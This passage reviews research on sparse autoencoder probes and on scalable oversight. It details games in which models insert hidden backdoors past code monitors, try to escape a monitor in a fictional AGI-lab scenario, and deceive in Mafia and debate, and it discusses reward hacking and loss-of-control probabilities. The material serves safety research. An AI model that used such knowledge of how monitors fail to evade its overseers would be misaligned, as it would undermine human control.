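Kantamneni and Engels were more hopeful at first. In *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, a post written after a two-week research sprint, they reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of cases, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but noted that the probes lost by the most when data were scarce, so counting wins made them look better than they were. They later added a note at the top of the post withdrawing the conclusion and calling the new results "substantially more negative".

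In the paper, they and their co-authors describe the work as a single, carefully tested data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs. They also concede that even a perfect list of a model's features might give probes only a slight advantage. They mainly recommend that researchers put as much effort into the baselines as into the method they hope will win.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes that used about 20 SAE latents fitted the training data but did worse on the new jailbreaks. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse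 than those trained on the original activation, which suggests that some of the useful information was in the dark matter.

The team decided to pause fundamental SAE research but keep SAEs as a tool. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results alone wouldn't have justified this. They also cited Kantamneni and colleagues' paper and other groups' failures at steering models and removing knowledge from them. The two probing studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

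Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, objected in the comments that sparse probing is the wrong test. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and discard those that track an irrelevant cue. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's features probably had to change their minds.

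Later work with artificial data gives the DeepMind side some support. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 16,384 known features, so that the linear representation hypothesis was true by construction. SAE latents were still imperfect detectors of those features in every SAE design they tested. Marks may be right about perfect SAEs, but current ones are unreliable even when the data fits the assumption they rely on.

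The interpretability company Goodfire reported a success with SAE probes in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, deployed them to filter personal information out of messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the probes had to learn from synthetic messages and then work on real ones. SAE probes handled this change better than any of the other probes. They matched a smaller fine-tuned model at marking the exact extent of each name or address, but did worse than that model when partial matches counted.

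Goodfire suggests that its results differ from those of earlier studies because its probes classified single tokens rather than whole prompts, many messages were in Japanese, and its SAE was narrower relative to the model. Its comparison also covers only one task, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAE probes sometimes do better on individual datasets. Goodfire's result shows that SAE probes are worth trying, but it doesn't overturn the average result.

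Other researchers still use SAEs to look for things they haven't defined in advance. In June 2026, Anthropic called them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour and described a version that averages activations over a whole turn of conversation, which leaves far fewer latents to read. A judge model rated the averaged latents better as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were less useful than ordinary latents for identifying which of ten turns they came from.

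DeepMind's team had expected that linear probes could monitor AI systems for unsafe behaviour using little compute. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, Engels and his co-authors worked with a Google team that added probes to production deployments of Gemini.

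## Estimating whether weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones

A probe that monitors Gemini is far simpler than Gemini. This is an example of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such supervision would succeed and how the odds change as the gap in ability widens.

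Some plans for controlling very advanced AI use a chain of oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that works, the stronger one then oversees an even stronger one. Engels and his co-authors call this nested scalable oversight (NSO). They point out that most assurances about it have been qualitative, while other dangerous technologies have to meet numerical limits. In the US, the fatality rate for aircraft must be below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and the core damage rate for nuclear reactors below 1 in 10,000 per year. The team wanted to take a first step towards a comparable failure rate for oversight.

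### General ability and skill at one game

The researchers treated oversight as a game between two players. The Guard is the overseer, and the Houdini, usually the abler model, tries to defeat the oversight. Models played both roles against one another and received a separate Elo rating for each. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

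H and G are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard. With equal ratings, each side wins half the games. A Guard rated 200 points higher wins 76% of games, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91%.

For general ability, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill at any one game to depend on general ability in three stages. A toddler can't play chess at all, and a slightly cleverer toddler can't either, so the curve starts flat. It then rises. At some point it flattens again, because nobody can play better than perfectly. If a is general ability, the rating E in one game is:

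- E = E₁ when a is below a₁
- E = E₁ + m(a − a₁) when a is between a₁ and a₂
- E = E₂ when a is above a₂

The slope m is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

The researchers checked this curve on Counting-to-21, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers had language models write programs to play the game, then ran the programs against each other. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose for stronger ones, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy, though the weaker models fitted the curve less well. This is a fairly easy test, because a game with a simple perfect strategy is bound to have a ceiling. It's less clear where the ceiling would be in a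 game of persuasion.

### The four oversight games

The main experiments used 14 models, with Arena ratings from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

In Mafia, five villagers play against one secret member of the Mafia. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager, and each day the surviving players talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers are the Guards. Models got better at both roles as general ability rose, but they improved faster as villagers. A villager's rating combines several skills, because villagers have to both spot the liar and persuade the others. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) later scored deceiving, detecting and sharing information separately in a smaller version of the game.

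In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is the Guard and both debaters are Houdinis, although one is arguing for the truth. Judges performed better as their general ability rose, but debaters didn't, which makes sense if a more persuasive model helps both sides equally. This pattern held on three sets of 20 questions, but on a fourth set neither role's performance changed much with general ability. The set-up follows *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), which found that stronger debaters made judges modestly more accurate.

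In Backdoor Code, the Houdini has to add a hidden fault to a working program without the program's original tests catching it, and the Guard has to say whether the program contains one. Guards started with the higher rating, but Houdinis gained more from general ability because more capable models more often produced a fault that worked. Guards found these working faults as easily as those from weaker models, which makes the Houdinis' gains less alarming. The rules don't penalise false alarms, so a Guard could win every game by flagging every program.

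Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company close to building artificial general intelligence. One model plays the company's AI and tries to escape, another plays the monitor, and a narrator decides what happens over five simulated months. Each pair of models played 50 games. Monitors improved with general ability, while the escaping AI's rating stayed mostly constant. The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the results depend partly on what that model treats as plausible. The narrator also repeated itself, with a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma appearing in 12% of the transcripts.

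Guards therefore gained more than Houdinis in every game except Backdoor Code. This favors oversight when both improve together, but a Guard in a chain always faces a stronger opponent.

### When extra steps help

Let g be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and d the gap between their ratings in the game. A chain with n equal steps starts with a Houdini that is only g/n points abler than the Guard. If the Guard wins, this Houdini becomes the next Guard and faces a model another g/n points up. A single failure breaks the chain, so the chance of success is a product:

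P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p comes from the Elo formula. The product is easiest to work out when both slopes are 1, so that a point of general ability is worth one point in the game in either role. A Houdini with the same general ability as the first Guard then has a game rating d − g points above it, or below it if the number is negative. The first opponent is g/n points higher than that. After each step both players move up by g/n, so the difference between them stays the same and every step has the same odds:

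P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400))]ⁿ

With a general gap of 400, the formula gives these results:

| Domain gap (d) | Chance of success | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each step | 50% | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| 0 | Whole chain | 50% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 400 | Each step | 9.1% | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| 400 | Whole chain | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |

Shorter steps are easier, but more of them have to succeed. When the domain gap is 0, a Guard is 400 points better at the game than a Houdini of equal general ability. Two steps are then better than one, but a third adds more risk than it removes. When the domain gap is 400, the Guard loses this advantage and would win only half the time against a Houdini of equal general ability. Dividing the gap in general ability into more steps therefore doesn't help, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best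 in this case.

A small advantage for the Guard isn't enough to make two steps better than one. With these slopes and a general gap of 400, the Guard would have to win at least 73% of games against an equally able Houdini. If its advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps for a gap of g approaches g × ln(10)/400, which is about 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500. In some of the simulations, a well-chosen chain raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

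### Estimates for the four games

The slopes in the real games aren't 1, so the researchers put the fitted lines into the product and looked for the best number of steps, up to 20. For a general gap of 400 they got:

| Game | Gains more from general ability | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

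Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but it is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 411*, and *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between models, both give the result as a success rate below 52%. This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that oversight works about half the time, when three of the four estimates are below 14%.

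All four estimates fall as the gap grows. A 2025 post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success rates are close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000, although in the paper Debate levels off near 50%. The post concludes that games that favour the Guard more strongly are an important direction for research.

These figures are all extrapolations, because the final Houdini always has a higher rating than any model tested. Adding 400 points to even the weakest model's rating gives 1503, while the strongest model's rating is 1377. The researchers extended the fitted lines to reach these higher ratings and assumed that neither line levels off.

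That assumption is especially doubtful for Backdoor Code. In the games they ran, the strongest Houdinis won no more than about half the time against the weakest Guards. The Houdini line rises because more capable models more often produce a fault that works, but they can't improve further this way once nearly every attempt works. Unless stronger models also learn to hide faults better, 10.0% is probably too pessimistic. Newer models may well have learned to do so, but we can't tell from the 2025 data whether they have.

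The Wargames estimate has a different problem. If the Houdini's line were flat, a larger gap wouldn't make the Houdini any harder to beat, and the estimate wouldn't fall. The paper calls the Houdini's rating mostly constant, but the authors' post describes it as rising slowly. A small slope is hard to measure from 13 models (Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play), but it affects the estimate a lot when the line is extended by hundreds of points.

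### The Compton constant

Engels and his co-authors write that "we may only get one chance" to control or align the first superhuman systems. They want people to be able to estimate the probability of failure, which they call the Compton constant after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton and colleagues estimated before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the chance of the explosion igniting the atmosphere was less than 3 in 100,000, and Compton supported the test on that basis.

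The authors say experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of superintelligence. By their account, Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton thought loss of control likely enough to be the default outcome, Yann LeCun considers the chance negligible, and Dario Amodei has put it at 10–20%. The authors give no estimate of their own, but they propose that their method could produce one if researchers applied it to more realistic settings, such as training models on human feedback. The Compton constant, the probability of losing control, would then be one minus the chance that the whole chain of oversight succeeds.

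A company might have to go through such a process many times. If each round fails with probability p, rounds are τ apart, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The control half-life is the time at which this chance has fallen to one half:

half-life = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

With a 10% chance of failure per round, the half-life is about 6.6 rounds. That is 6.6 years at one round a year, but just over half a year at one round a month. Reducing the number of risky rounds is therefore useful even if nobody can make a single round safer. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per round, comparable to the limit for aircraft, would give a half-life of about 69,000 rounds.

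The formula assumes that rounds are independent and have the same chance of failure. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the oversight method has a flaw that makes it fail in the first round, and that otherwise it works every time. The first round is just as risky, but the chance of keeping control stays at 90% however many rounds follow. So the failure rate for one round doesn't determine a half-life unless we also know how failures in different rounds are related.

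The NSO product depends on the same assumption. The authors acknowledge that links between steps could make errors better or worse. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar formula for chains of AI agents and warns that models from the same family often share biases, so their errors aren't independent. Shared blind spots could make a chain safer than the product implies, because the steps would tend to succeed or fail together. But they could also help a bad model get past its overseer, if it can use its own weaknesses to predict what the overseer will miss.

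### From games to real oversight

The Houdinis in these games were ordinary models instructed to act as adversaries. A model that became deceptive through training might behave quite differently, and planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. Engels and his co-authors would have preferred to fine-tune models for the adversarial role, but couldn't do this across the whole range because many were proprietary.

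*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closer to the settings they recommend. In it, a weaker judge supervised the training of a stronger model. Debate reduced reward hacking, where a model learns to win the judge's approval without doing the task better. However, convincing the judge of a correct solution was considerably harder for models to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. This gives some reason to doubt that debaters' ratings would stay flat if training rewarded winning.

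The measure of general ability, Chatbot Arena ratings, is also unreliable. An audit that Clark reported in the same newsletter issue as the oversight paper found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 in one month. Engels and his co-authors cite the audit and call the ratings reasonable but imperfect. Even without this selective publishing, the ratings measure which answers people prefer. A gap of 400 points means users would choose the higher-rated model's answer about 91% of the time, but it needn't correspond to a fixed difference in the ability to deceive or to detect deception.

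This scale also doesn't rate humans. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes this point about Mafia-type games, where ratings compare models only with other models. It matters for NSO because people would have to oversee the first model in the chain, or have some other reason to trust it. Without a rating for people, nobody can say how large the gap is between them and that model.

Later studies of debate suggest that a single number for general ability leaves out too much. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic's arguments helped the judge in the three most capable of five pairs of models. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairs, debate had no effect, and the judges checked much less once a critic was added.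 Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found mixed results for AI judges, though the narrow gap between debaters and judges among the proprietary models may partly explain this. If people are better judges, experiments that use weak models in their place could underestimate human oversight. None of these three debate studies repeats the 2025 ability curves on newer models, so they test the assumptions behind the estimates more than the estimates themselves.

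Clark took a more hopeful lesson from the oversight paper. He suggested that a weak overseer could supervise a much stronger system if it could take, say, 100 actions for each one the stronger system takes. The idea is sensible, but the games don't test it. In Wargames, for example, both sides had five actions a month.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also wanted numerical guarantees, but they set a target failure rate instead of predicting one. In their method, several weaker overseers score each action that a stronger agent proposes, and the system penalizes the agent when those scores differ from the scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system adjusts the penalty after every action. With a target of 5%, one violation raises the penalty by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. Over time, the violation rate settles at or below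 the target, even if the agent faces adversarial situations. In a test on software tasks, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned agent's violation rate close to the target.

This avoids the need for Elo curves, but the system has to detect violations and keep operating after them. It suits repeated mistakes that people can detect and survive, whereas the Compton constant concerns a failure that may be permanent the first time it happens.
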